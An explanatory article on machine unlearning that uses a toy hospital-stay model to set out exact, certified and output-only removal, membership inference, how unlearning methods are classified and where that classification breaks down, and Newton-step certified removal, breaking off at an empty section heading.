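# Model shifting and model replacement: two ways to remove information from a trained model

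## What would it mean to remove information from a trained model?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. The obvious method is to train a new model without the data, which works but can take as much computation as the original training. Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts, many of which alter the trained model directly, by shifting its parameters or by replacing or pruning some of its parts. They use "remove" in several senses, and how much a shortcut achieves depends on which sense they mean.

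Privacy law was the first motive for removing information from trained models. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", which lets them demand that companies delete their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that the legal question is still open. Copyright disputes over the books and images in training sets added another motive. Safety researchers also want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

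### What training leaves behind

A hypothetical clinic has four records and wants to use the number of chronic conditions a patient has to predict how many nights the patient will spend in hospital in a year.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Nights in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 |
| Chen | 2 | 5 |
| Dora | 1 | 12 |

The clinic's model is a single multiplication: predicted nights = w × conditions. Its only parameter is w. A parameter is a number set by training rather than by a programmer, and a large language model has billions of them.

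Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The clinic uses a common one, the sum of the squared differences between each patient's actual and predicted nights. Training looks for the w with the smallest loss by using the gradient, which is the slope of the loss as w changes. For these four records, the gradient is 20w − 60. At w = 0 it is −60, so the loss falls as w grows, and the training program increases w slightly. It repeats this until the gradient reaches zero, at w = 3.

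The finished model is just the number 3. If Dora asks the clinic to delete her data and the clinic erases her row from the table, the model goes on making the same predictions, because it no longer uses the table. Her record can also be inferred from the model. The best w equals the sum of conditions times nights, divided by the sum of the squared conditions, and for the other three patients that comes to 18/9 = 2. Anyone who knows those three records and the training rule can tell from the 3 that the training data included another record. If they also know that Dora has one condition, they can solve (18 + y)/10 = 3 for her number of nights and get exactly y = 12.

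Recovering a record from a real model is much harder than this, but so is erasing it. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) observe in *Machine Unlearning* that every record can affect every parameter in a neural network. The file therefore has no separate part for Dora that the clinic could cut out.

### The retrained model as the standard

Researchers call Dora's record the forget set, the other three records the retain set, and a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone the retrained model. In this example, the retrained model has w = 2. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the retrained model as the baseline for judging every other method, and most formal definitions do the same. This makes sense for a deletion request because the retrained model is what the clinic would have had if Dora had never handed over her record.

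Retraining the clinic's model takes one line of arithmetic, but Bogen and colleagues say the cost of retraining today's large generative models is often prohibitive. Thousands of people may also ask for deletion at different times. A developer can batch their requests, but privacy laws set deadlines for answering (California's allows a few months at most).

Sometimes retraining is impossible. In federated learning, where the training data stay on users' own devices, the developer may have no access to them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, add that the original training pipeline and detailed records of where the data came from may no longer exist. They propose keeping the retrained model as the definition of removal even where nobody can build it, and having researchers compare against a stated substitute, such as the last version of the model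 saved before training on the forget set began.

### Exact, certified and output-only removal

The clinic's training always ends at the same w. Training a neural network usually doesn't, since it starts from random parameter values and goes through the records in shuffled order, so two runs on identical data end in different places. There is no single retrained model to match, only a probability distribution over the models that retraining could produce. Exact removal means that the altered model has the same distribution as the retrained model. For every set T of possible models,

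P(altered model is in T) = P(retrained model is in T).

An observer with the altered model and unlimited computing power can then do no better than chance at telling whether Dora's record was ever in the training data. For the clinic, exact removal means the result is 2.

Suppose a method that needs less computation than retraining gives 2.01 instead. An observer who can compute the 2 will still notice the extra 0.01 and conclude that the clinic removed somebody. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a linear model that has one weight per training record, where any nonzero weight, however small, reveals that the record was there. Being close to the retrained parameters is therefore not enough, because removal should be judged by how well an observer can tell the resulting model from a retrained one.

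Guo and colleagues turned this into a definition. They borrowed its form from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one person's record can change what a computation releases. Certified removal requires, for every training set, every removed record and every set T of models, that

P(altered model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. The number ε caps the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the cap fails. The clinic's 2.01 fails this test for every ε, because retraining never produces 2.01 and no multiple of zero covers a probability of one. Random noise changes that. If the clinic adds noise during training that is large compared with 0.01, models centred on 2 and models centred on 2.01 become hard to tell apart, and a certificate is possible.

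When δ = 0, studying the model can multiply an observer's odds that the clinic removed Dora's record by at most e^ε. At ε = 0 that factor is one, so removal is exact and an observer who started at 50% stays there. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.72, so 50% can rise to at most 73%, and 1% to at most 2.7%. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) gives the general ceiling for an observer who starts from even odds as 1/(1 + e^−ε). At ε = 5 the ceiling is 99.3%, which is a very weak worst-case guarantee, though actual attacks may fall far short of it. "Certified" removal therefore means little unless ε is known. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, note that the literature recommends values below 1 and that practitioners use larger ones anyway.

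A clinic that had trained its model with differential privacy from the start could leave it unchanged when Dora asks for her record to be removed, since the record never had much influence. But Guo and colleagues say accuracy suffers significantly in most such models. The protection also weakens as deletion requests accumulate. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard bound for k records as kε, so at ε = 0.5 the bound for ten deletions is 5.

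A weaker aim is to match only the outputs. Baumhauer and colleagues proposed it because nobody understands well enough how a neural network stores what it has learned. Their definition requires the altered model's outputs to have the same distribution as the retrained model's, but it doesn't constrain the parameters. The clinic could meet it by keeping w = 3 and adding a line of code that subtracts one night per condition from each prediction. Every answer would then equal the retrained model's, but the stored file would still contain the 3, and anyone who obtained the file could work out Dora's twelve nights as before.

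Xu and colleagues call unlearning "strong" when the parameter distributions approximately match and "weak" when only the outputs match. Weak unlearning may be enough for a model that people can only query, but it protects very little once the developer publishes the parameters.

### Membership inference

Researchers can't determine a distribution from a single neural network, so when they have no proof of removal, they test for it. The usual test is membership inference, which uses a model's behavior to guess whether a given record was in its training data. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), Shokri and colleagues introduced it using "shadow models". The tester trains many imitations of the target model, some with Dora's record and some without, and notes how each behaves on that record. The tester then assigns the target to the group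 it resembles more. In the clinic example, the squared error on Dora's record is 81 for a model trained with it and 100 for one trained without it, so an error of 81 indicates that the target was trained with her record.

After a removal, the error should be 100, not higher. A method that went too far and lowered w to 1 would produce an error of 121. No retrained model produces that error, so the observer would again know that the clinic had tampered with something.

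The test is much less effective on language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run one of the strongest known versions of the test at scale. They scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random outside one, where 0.5 is guessing. On models trained for one pass over their data, as is common in large training runs, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for a model of 489 million parameters it was 0.547. Repetition made records easier to identify. On a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much.

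If membership inference barely beats guessing on a model before anyone tries to remove information from it, its failure afterwards is almost no evidence that the information is gone.

### Records, knowledge and outputs

Suppose the clinic has retrained without Dora and now uses w = 2. Then Ana asks for deletion too. Retraining on Ben and Chen alone gives w = 16/8 = 2, so the removal is exact but leaves the model unchanged. The model still predicts two nights for a patient with one condition, which is the figure in Ana's deleted record.

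This is the correct outcome, because Ben's and Chen's records contain the same pattern as Ana's, so hers had added nothing to the result. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that removing records takes away only the additional knowledge that came from training on them. If the retrained model gets a forgotten record right by generalizing from other data, the altered model should too. Xu and colleagues' claim that exact unlearning keeps attackers from recovering any information from the model is too strong, unless "information" means what the forget set alone supplied. Even then, attackers still have some methods available, such as comparing the model before and after unlearning.

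If Ana wants nobody to be able to infer her two nights, the clinic has to remove the knowledge that each condition goes with about two nights. Triantafillou and colleagues sketch a definition of this kind of removal: the altered model should match one trained without any example of the concept. The set of such examples can be far larger than the forget set, and they concede that developers often can't list it. For the clinic, it is the entire table, so there would be no data left to train a model on.

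The clinic could also block an output by adding a rule to refuse every question about Ana. This would not change the parameter. A similar rule for Dora in the original model would achieve even less, because w would stay at 3 and the predictions for all the other patients would stay 50% higher than the retrained model's.

Larger models show the same gaps. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and later has to remove them. A model that refuses to answer the problems in those traces would pass a test of its outputs while keeping the skill it gained from them. The retraining standard also requires removing that skill, to the extent that a model retrained without the traces would lack it.

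Bogen and colleagues describe the opposite case. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, which included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still produce a recognizable Mickey because he appears in people's personal photographs in the training data. A studio that objects to such output therefore gains little from having its own images removed. Similarly, a safety team gains little from deleting one manual on toxins if the retain set contains the same chemistry.

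Inconsistent vocabulary makes this needlessly hard. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for the removal of records. Triantafillou and colleagues, writing in the same year, would call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of concepts and behaviours. Other authors switch between the two senses. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) treats the retrained model as the ideal but defines a request as a set of entities and the forget set as the model's knowledge about them. A list of entities doesn't determine which training records to leave out, so it's unclear which retrained model would be the ideal.

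## How are methods that alter the model sorted, and where does the sorting fail?

The names for unlearning methods are about as inconsistent as the names for unlearning goals. Several later authors use the classification from Xu and colleagues' 2023 survey, which divides the methods into data reorganization and model manipulation. Data reorganization changes the training data and relies on further training to change the model, while model manipulation changes the trained parameters directly.

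### The 2023 classification

The data half contains three kinds of method. Data obfuscation continues the training on misleading data. Graves and colleagues gave the forget set random wrong labels and trained the model on them for a few more rounds. Data pruning, of which sharded training (SISA) is the best-known example, divides the records among several small models from the start, so a deletion request requires retraining only the one that used the record. Data replacement trains on a transformed version of the records, such as the sums in Cao and Yang's 2015 method. The clinic could keep two sums, 30 for conditions times nights and 10 for squared conditions, and compute w = 30/10 = 3. When Dora asks for deletion, it subtracts her 12 from the first sum and her 1 from the second, and gets w = 18/9 = 2 without looking at anyone else's record.

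The model half also contains three kinds. Model shifting adds a correction to the trained parameters:

w_u = w + δ

Here w stands for the original parameters, w_u for the altered ones and δ for the correction (unrelated to the δ in certified removal). For the clinic, w is 3 and the right δ is −1. Finding δ without retraining is the hard part. Xu and colleagues say it is usually extremely difficult to calculate how much one record influenced a deep network's parameters, so many shifting methods work only under special assumptions about the model.

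Model replacement keeps the parameters that the forget set did not affect and swaps the others for values calculated in advance:

w_u = w_noeffect ∪ w_pre

The clinic's model has only one parameter, which every record affects, so replacement would keep nothing of the original model. But suppose the clinic predicted the average number of nights separately for patients with one condition and patients with two. Ana and Dora average 7 nights, and Ben and Chen average 4. If the clinic had also stored what each average would be without each patient, it could answer Dora's request by replacing the 7 with the stored 2 and leaving the 4 alone. Xu and colleagues consider replacement suitable only for models with this kind of structure, mainly decision trees and forests of them.

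Model pruning deletes parameters. Xu and colleagues write it as w_u = w/δ, where the slash means removal and δ now stands for the parameters to delete. Developers usually fine-tune the model afterwards to recover the accuracy lost through deletion.

"Pruning" and "replacement" therefore each have two meanings, depending on which half of the classification they come from. In their table comparing all six kinds of method, Xu and colleagues also mistakenly swapped the short descriptions of model pruning and model replacement, so that pruning "replaces partial parameters" and replacement "prunes some parameters". The mistake is in both the preprint and the version in *ACM Computing Surveys*. Heng Xu (2025), the survey's lead author, corrected it in a doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient Machine Unlearning Based on Explainable Techniques*, but did not move the listed advantages of each method,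 so readers of the survey need to swap only the descriptions.

### Pruning

Wang and colleagues designed a pruning method for federated learning that removes a whole class, such as every picture of a cat. They worked on convolutional networks, a common kind of image classifier whose layers consist of channels that each respond to some visual pattern. To find the channels that matter most for cats, they used TF-IDF, a score from document search that is high when a word is frequent in one document and rare in others. They treated each channel as a word and each class as a document, so a channel scores high for cats if it responds strongly to cats and rarely to anything else. They deleted the high-scoring channels and fine-tuned the remaining network.

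Channels rarely serve only one class. Xu and colleagues point out that deleting them also damages the other classes, so the model is unusable until fine-tuning is complete. Heng Xu's thesis gives this damage as a reason to avoid pruning, since it erases information about data the developer meant to keep.

Pruning may also erase too little. The cat pictures helped set the parameters of the surviving channels, and neither the deletion nor the fine-tuning aims to undo that. The pruned network also has fewer channels than a retrained one, which anyone can see by counting them. A network trained without cats would have kept those channels and found other uses for them.

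For language models, there is evidence against pruning's assumption that knowledge sits in particular places. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes controlled experiments in which unlearning worked equally well when researchers modified randomly selected regions of the model. This suggests that the success of pruning methods may not depend on finding the right parameters to delete.

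Xu and colleagues' other main example of pruning is linear filtration, by Baumhauer and colleagues. It treats a classifier as two stages: a network that extracts features from the input, and a final linear layer that turns the features into one score per class. To remove a class, the developer applies a linear filter to the scores. Because the filter and the final layer are both linear, the developer can combine them into a single layer by changing the final layer's parameters. Baumhauer and colleagues defined four such filters, called naive unlearning, normalization, randomization and zeroing.

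This is quick, but "pruning" is a loose name for it, because the developer mostly rewrites the last layer and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Xu and colleagues warn that an attacker who obtains those earlier layers may still recover information about the removed class. Baumhauer and colleagues' definition of removal allows this because it covers only the model's outputs.

### Does the kind of method determine the guarantee?

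Xu and colleagues list sixteen studies of model manipulation and classify each by whether it aims for exact, strong (approximate) or weak (output-only) removal. They also note which methods need intermediate results that the developer stored during training.

| Kind of method | Studies | Exact | Strong | Weak | Need stored results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Replacement | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
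| Pruning | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether a method is a shift or a replacement doesn't determine what it guarantees, because both kinds include exact and approximate methods. The exact shift is a set of procedures by Schelter and colleagues for simple models such as ridge regression, which is related to the clinic's model. The two exact replacements, HedgeCut and DaRE, are for trees. The approximate replacements are DeltaGrad, for models trained by gradient descent, and WGAN unlearning, for deep classifiers.

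The type of model is a better guide to whether a method is exact, since none of the exact methods is for a deep network. All three exact methods also need stored results, while eight of the inexact methods store nothing. Sixteen studies that the authors chose themselves can't establish a rule, but the pattern may arise because a developer who wants to match the retrained model exactly has to either redo the training or have kept enough from the first time to avoid redoing it.

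The column also shows that, by Xu and colleagues' own count, half of these papers use intermediate data, although they write in the survey that "few" do. Among the studies of data reorganization, ten of fourteen use it. Even this count understates the preparation some methods need. Guo and colleagues' certified removal is counted as storing nothing, but it works only if the developer added noise during training.

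"Strong" is also a much looser label than its definition suggests. Of the nine shifts labeled strong, three have a theoretical certificate and two have a calculated upper bound on the information that remains. For the other four, the table lists only tests, such as attacks on the model or its accuracy on the forget set. Passing these tests doesn't show that the altered and retrained parameters have similar distributions.

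WGAN unlearning is probably mislabeled. Chen and colleagues designed it to make a model less confident about the forget set. They train the already trained model further against a discriminator, a second network whose task is to distinguish the model's outputs on the forget set from its outputs on data from elsewhere. Training ends when the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. Because the procedure concerns only outputs, its target is weak removal at best under Xu and colleagues' definitions. Even that label is too strong, because the discriminator is never given the outputs of a retrained model.

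The labels in the data half are also inconsistent. Xu and colleagues call sharded training "strong" but call GraphEraser, which applies the same design to networks of linked records, "exact". *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) calls sharded training exact.

### Methods that fit several classes, or none

The formula for shifting fits any method that keeps the same set of parameters, because the new values always equal the old values plus some δ. Even full retraining fits, since the clinic's retrained model is 3 + (−1). Shifting is a useful category only if it means that the developer gets the new values by starting from the trained ones and working out a correction.

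DeltaGrad, by Wu and colleagues, shows how much trouble this causes. It repeats the original training without the forget set, but with less computation. Suppose the clinic's program subtracts 0.01 times the gradient from w at each step. In the original training, the first step took w from 0 to 0.6, where the gradient was −48, and the clinic stored both numbers. Without Dora, the first step takes w only to 0.36. The next step requires the gradient at 0.36 for Ana, Ben and Chen.

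The program could compute the gradient for the other three patients from their records, but DeltaGrad starts from the stored −48 instead. The gradient for all four patients rises by 20 for every unit of w, so at 0.36 it is −48 + 20 × (0.36 − 0.6) = −52.8. Dora's share of that is 2 × 0.36 − 24 = −23.28. Subtracting it leaves −29.52, which is exactly the gradient for the other three. The program needed only Dora's record, and in a table of a million patients that would avoid nearly all the computation.

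The result is exact here because the gradient of the clinic's loss rises at a constant rate. In a neural network the rate changes, and DeltaGrad has to estimate it from earlier steps. The estimates become less accurate over time, so at some steps DeltaGrad computes the full gradient on the retain set.

Xu and colleagues call this replacement, presumably because it relies on stored values. But those values come from training that included Dora, and every parameter in the model changes. Yi Xu (2024), a different author, uses the same three kinds in *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* and gives DeltaGrad as the example of shifting. That isn't right either, because DeltaGrad goes back to 0 and approximately repeats the training, rather than correcting the finished value of 3.

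FedEraser, by Liu and colleagues, does something similar for federated learning. During training, the central server stores the updates that each client (a phone or a hospital, say) sends. When a client asks to leave, the remaining clients train for several more rounds. The server uses this training to recalibrate their old updates, then combines them into a new model. Recalibration is necessary because, as Heng Xu explains, each client calculates its update from the current shared model, so removing one client from an early round makes every client's later updates wrong.

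Xu and colleagues and Yi Xu both classify FedEraser as pruning, although it deletes a client's history and no parameters. Xu and colleagues leave it out of their table of sixteen studies. They report that the method gets much less effective as removal requests accumulate, because the server doesn't revise the stored updates after a removal.

Amnesiac unlearning, which Graves and colleagues proposed alongside their relabelling method, also depends on stored updates. The developer saves the change each batch made to the parameters, and later subtracts the changes made by the batches that contained data from the forget set. Xu and colleagues class this as shifting, so they have put three methods that work from a stored training history into three different classes. The subtraction is flawed because later batches started from parameters that the forget set had already changed, a problem that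 FedEraser's recalibration is meant to reduce.

WGAN unlearning is a shift because it changes the trained parameters by further training and uses no precalculated parts. But Xu and colleagues classify it as replacement, perhaps because the adversarial training produces a whole new model.

Conversely, Xu and colleagues classify sharded training as a data method because the developer divides up the records, but the developer fulfills a deletion request by replacing one small model with another. Training the new part after the request doesn't exclude the method from replacement, because DaRE also retrains parts of its trees after a request, and Xu and colleagues count it as replacement.

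The distinction between methods that alter the data and methods that alter the model is no clearer. Training on wrong labels reorganizes the data, but it also moves the parameters from w to w + δ. Cadet and colleagues list Saliency Unlearning under both data obfuscation and model shifting. Heng Xu's own later method for federated learning is just as hard to classify, because it finds the channels that most affect the unwanted class, as a pruning method would, and then fine-tunes only those channels on wrongly labelled examples.

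A better test for replacement is whether the new part depends on the forget set. HedgeCut, DaRE and sharded training pass, whether the developer prepares the new part early or late. DeltaGrad fails because its stored values contain the forget set's influence, and WGAN unlearning fails because it starts from the full trained model. A shift starts from parameters that the forget set influenced, so whatever the correction misses stays in the model. Replacement can also leave influence behind if the forget set affected a part that the developer kept.

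### Rival classifications

Ren and colleagues sort methods for language models by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods are meant to eliminate knowledge from the model, while suppression-intended methods are meant only to keep it out of the model's output. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set, belongs to the removal group. Representation misdirection, which trains some of the layers so that text from the forget set produces a random internal pattern, belongs to the suppression group. The 2023 classification puts both methods in the same group because both shift parameters by further training.

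This distinction helps in deciding what a request calls for. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may only need to control the outputs. They also sensibly apply the distinction to adapters, which are small sets of added parameters trained while the original network stays fixed. They say this method can't truly erase anything, whatever the adapter's training objective, since anyone who can detach the adapter has the original model back.

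For methods that change the original parameters, the designers' intention is poor evidence of the result. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that no theory guarantees that gradient ascent removes the influence of data from a language model and citing growing evidence that it may only suppress that influence. They also put pruning in the suppression group, even though it deletes parameters.

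*Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) sorts methods by the part of the system that the developer works on. The main groups are data-centric, parameter-centric and architecture-centric methods. There are also groups for hybrids and for methods that fit none of these groups, such as changes to the prompt. FedEraser is architecture-centric because it changes how the server combines updates, and sharded training is a hybrid. This placement of FedEraser makes more sense than filing it under pruning. The scheme also suits an engineer who needs to know what to build and whether the change can be undone. Lizzo and Heck say that added modules are often efficient and reversible but leave the underlying parameters intact.

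Their scheme is less helpful as a guide to what happens inside the model. They call gradient ascent data-centric because they see it as a variant of retraining, though it changes the parameters directly. They call subtracting a task vector, which is the difference that fine-tuning on a task makes to the parameters, parameter-centric. Yet both methods add a δ to the trained model. Adapters end up in more than one group, since an adapter trained on the forget set and then negated is parameter-centric, while extra unlearning layers are a hybrid. Lizzo and Heck treat pruning as a neighbouring technique that compresses models without targeting particular knowledge. That description fits ordinary pruning but not Wang and colleagues' method.

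Yi Xu divides methods for language models more simply, into those that tune parameters and those that don't. In-context unlearning belongs to the second group. It adds examples to the prompt, some with deliberately wrong labels, to steer the model away from what it learned. Because methods in this group don't change the parameters, everything the model learned is still in the model file.

For a developer with a model already in use, the most practical question is whether a method requires preparation before training. Cadet and colleagues compared eighteen methods that need no special training procedure, using two types of image classifier, five datasets and more than 100,000 models. Their selection excluded sharded training, and they note that replacement often relies on strong assumptions about training too. Results varied widely even among methods that simply train the model further. Fine-tuning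 was a reliable baseline with well-chosen settings, while gradient ascent consistently did poorly.

The clinic example shows why preparation matters. If the clinic kept only the 3, it can't remove Dora exactly, even if she supplies her record again, because it also needs the sum of the squared conditions, which was 10. If that sum had been 100, the same 3 and the same record would give (300 − 12)/(100 − 1), or about 2.91, instead of 2.

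## How does a calculated shift cancel one record in a simple model?

If a model's loss is simple enough, a developer can calculate the shift instead of searching for it by further training. The calculation uses the trained parameters, the gradient of the loss on the unwanted record, and the curvature of the loss on the other records. Guo and colleagues based their 2020 certified removal method on this calculation, and much of the later work on certificates refines it.

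### The Newton step

A simple model predicts the same number w for everyone and is trained on the values 2, 4 and 9. The loss for a value y is ½(w − y)², so its gradient is w − y. The three gradients add up to 3w − 15, which is zero at w = 5, the mean. The developer now wants to remove the 9.

At w = 5, the gradients for the three records are 3, 1 and −4, which sum to zero. Removing the 9 leaves a gradient of 4, so 5 no longer minimizes the loss. The distance to the new minimum depends on how fast the gradient changes with w, which is the second derivative of the loss, or the Hessian, H. The gradient on the retain set is 2w − 6, so H = 2. The gradient therefore falls by 2 for each unit that w decreases, and reaches zero two units lower, at w = 3. Retraining would give the same value, the mean of 2 and 4.

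The general formula follows the same reasoning. Let w* be the trained parameters and Δ the removed record's gradient at w*. The full gradient at w* is zero, so the retain set's gradient there must be −Δ. If it changes at the constant rate H, then at another point w it equals −Δ + H(w − w*). Setting this to zero gives

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

In the example, the formula gives 5 + (−4)/2 = 3. It is one step of Newton's method, a standard way of finding where a function reaches zero. The formula also produces the clinic's correction. For Dora's record, Δ is −18 and H is 18, so the shift is −1.

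With d parameters, Δ becomes a list of d numbers and H becomes a d × d table of how each parameter affects each entry of the gradient. For n records, building H takes about d²n operations and inverting it takes about d³. The developer can build H before any request arrives. This is practical for a thousand parameters, but with a billion, H would have 10¹⁸ entries.

Statisticians call H⁻¹Δ the influence function of a record. Cook and Weisberg described it in 1982, and Koh and Liang (2017) used it to trace a model's predictions back to training records. The usual version computes the curvature H from all the data, including the record being removed. In the example, that would make H = 3 and move w to 3.67, so H has to come from the retain set alone for the result to be exact.

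### The residual

The step was exact because the gradient of a squared loss is a straight line, which isn't true of most losses. Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, uses the loss e^w − yw and predicts e^w. The gradient for one record is e^w − y, so training on 2, 4 and 9 again gives a prediction of 5. Δ is again −4, but H is now 2e^w = 10. The step lowers w by 0.4, and the prediction becomes 5 × e^−0.4, or about 3.35.

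| | Squared loss | e^w − yw |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before removal | 5 | 5 |
| After the step | 3 | 3.35 |
| After retraining | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient left on the retain set | 0 | 0.70 |

The step falls short because the curvature drops from 10 to 6.7 during the step, while the formula uses 10 throughout. Guo and colleagues use the term "gradient residual" for the gradient that remains on the retain set after the step. Here it is 2 × 3.35 − 6, or about 0.70. It is zero only at the retrained optimum, and the developer can compute it without retraining.

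The size of the residual depends on the record. If the developer removes the 4 instead of the 9, the step is only 0.1 and the prediction becomes 5.53, against 5.5 for retraining. The residual is about 0.05. The step is a quarter as long as the one for the 9, but the residual is roughly a fourteenth as large, because for short steps the residual grows with the square of the step.

### Why a small residual still leaks

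Suppose the developer decides that 3.35 is close enough to 3 and publishes it. As with the clinic's 2.01, an observer who knows the other records can tell that the developer removed something. The observer can also work out the missing value by calling it y, writing the result of the training and the step in terms of y, and setting that result equal to 3.35. The only non-negative solution is 9, so the deleted record is still fully recoverable even though the step moved the model most of the way to the retrained one.

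Guo and colleagues' example with one weight per record is also an argument against judging removal by distance, but not against the Newton step. With a squared loss and a penalty on large weights, that step would bring the removed record's weight to exactly zero.

### Hiding the residual with noise

Their remedy is loss perturbation, a method from work on differential privacy by Chaudhuri and colleagues (2011). Before training, the developer draws a random list of numbers b, one per parameter, and adds b·w to the loss. Training then ends where the gradient of the original loss is −b instead of zero.

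The ordinary gradient on the retain set is now −b for a retrained model and u − b for a shifted model, where u is the residual. If b is usually much larger than u, the two gradients look almost the same to an observer. In the squared-loss example, the noise moves the trained value to 5 − b/3, and the step then moves it to 3 − b/2, the value that retraining with the same b would have given.

The developer has to keep b secret and add it before anyone asks for deletion. Sekhari and colleagues (2021) removed the second condition by adding noise to the parameters after the step and comparing the result with a retrained model that gets the same kind of noise. Most later papers do the same. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) gives a sharper analysis of how accurate Sekhari and colleagues' noisy model remains.

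### What the theorems assume and prove

Guo and colleagues' results cover linear models, whose predictions depend on a weighted sum of the features. The loss must be convex, meaning that it never curves downward, and training must include a penalty of (λn/2)‖w‖² on large weights. Theorem 1 adds three conditions. No record's gradient may be longer than some constant C at any w, no record's list of features may be longer than 1, and the second derivative of the loss may change at a rate of at most γ. Then

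residual ≤ γ(n − 1)‖H⁻¹Δ‖² ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

The first bound contains the square of the step, as in the example. The second bound is a worst case over all records. The penalty keeps the curvature at or above λ(n − 1), and Δ can't be longer than 2C, so the step is at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)). The residual therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The distance to the retrained parameters is at most the residual divided by the curvature, so it shrinks as 1/n².

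The proof has a small gap. It evaluates the Hessian at a single intermediate point, which may not exist when the model has several parameters. Averaging the Hessian over the whole step closes the gap and halves the bound.

The loss e^w − yw shows what a residual is, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because its gradient and the rate at which its curvature changes both grow without limit as w increases, and because the example has no penalty. The theorem does apply to logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no questions, with C = 1 and γ = ¼. The worst-case bound is then 1/(λ²(n − 1)), which for 10,001 records is 1 if λ = 0.01 and 100 if λ = 0.001.

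Losses with exponential growth need a different condition. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, require only that the third derivative never exceed M times the second. For e^w − yw, both derivatives equal e^w, so M = 1. Their method takes several slightly damped Newton steps and then adds noise shaped to fit the data. It still needs a penalty, and the number of steps depends mainly on the penalty's strength, the share of data removed and how badly the original model predicts the removed records.

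Theorem 2 converts a bound on the residual into a bound on probabilities. A shifted model with noise b and residual u is exactly the optimum of a training run with noise b − u, so shifting the model is equivalent to retraining it with a slightly different random draw. If the length of u is at most r for every b, and moving b by up to r never changes its probability density by more than a factor of e^ε, then the densities of the shifted and retrained models also differ by at most that factor.

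Theorem 3 gives two kinds of noise that work. The first has a density proportional to e^(−ε‖b‖/r), where r is the bound on the residual, and achieves certified removal with δ = 0. The second is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of cr/ε for each parameter, and gives δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). For δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, so the standard deviation must be about 4.4r at ε = 1, and it doubles each time ε is halved.

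With a squared loss, r is zero, so the step removes the record exactly, without noise. This holds only if training reached the exact minimum. Suppose it stopped at 4.9 instead of 5, where the full gradient is −0.3. Δ is then −4.1, the step leads to 2.85, and the residual is −0.3, equal to the full gradient where training stopped. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) reports the same problem for a penalized squared loss on the NYU-Depth image dataset. The residual stayed above zero even after long training, so the certificate still required noise.

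### The experiments

The worst-case bound is too loose for practical use, so Guo and colleagues also derived one that the developer can compute from the actual step and the retained data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case one, though still far above the true residual. The developer adds up these bounds over successive removals and retrains when the total passes σε/c, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise chosen at the start.

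| Data | Task | Time per removal | Time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Telling 3s from 8s | 0.04 seconds | 15.6 seconds |
| LSUN | Recognizing types of scene | 0.48 seconds | 124 seconds |
| SST | Judging whether film reviews are positive | 0.07 seconds | 61.5 seconds |
| SVHN | Reading house numbers | 0.27 seconds | 1.5 hours |

On LSUN, with a million images, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the model supported more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. Supporting these removals lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. The paper calls this drop small, but it is present from the first day, even if nobody ever asks for deletion.

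Only the MNIST model is linear from start to finish. For LSUN and SST, a large pretrained network first turned each image or review into a list of features, and the certificate covers only the linear layer on top. The LSUN features came from a network trained on a billion Instagram images, none of which the method can remove. For SVHN, the team trained the feature network with differential privacy, so the total ε is the sum of the network's ε and the removal's ε. At a total of about 0.1, the combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

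The MNIST digits that required the largest steps were oddly shaped, and those that required the smallest were typical 3s and 8s. Doikov and Koloskova prove that the original and retrained models are close together when the retrained one predicts the removed data well. Both findings match the example, where the 9 was much harder to remove than the 4. Removing unusual people's records uses more of the removal budget, and those people are probably also the easiest for an observer to identify.

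### Successive deletions

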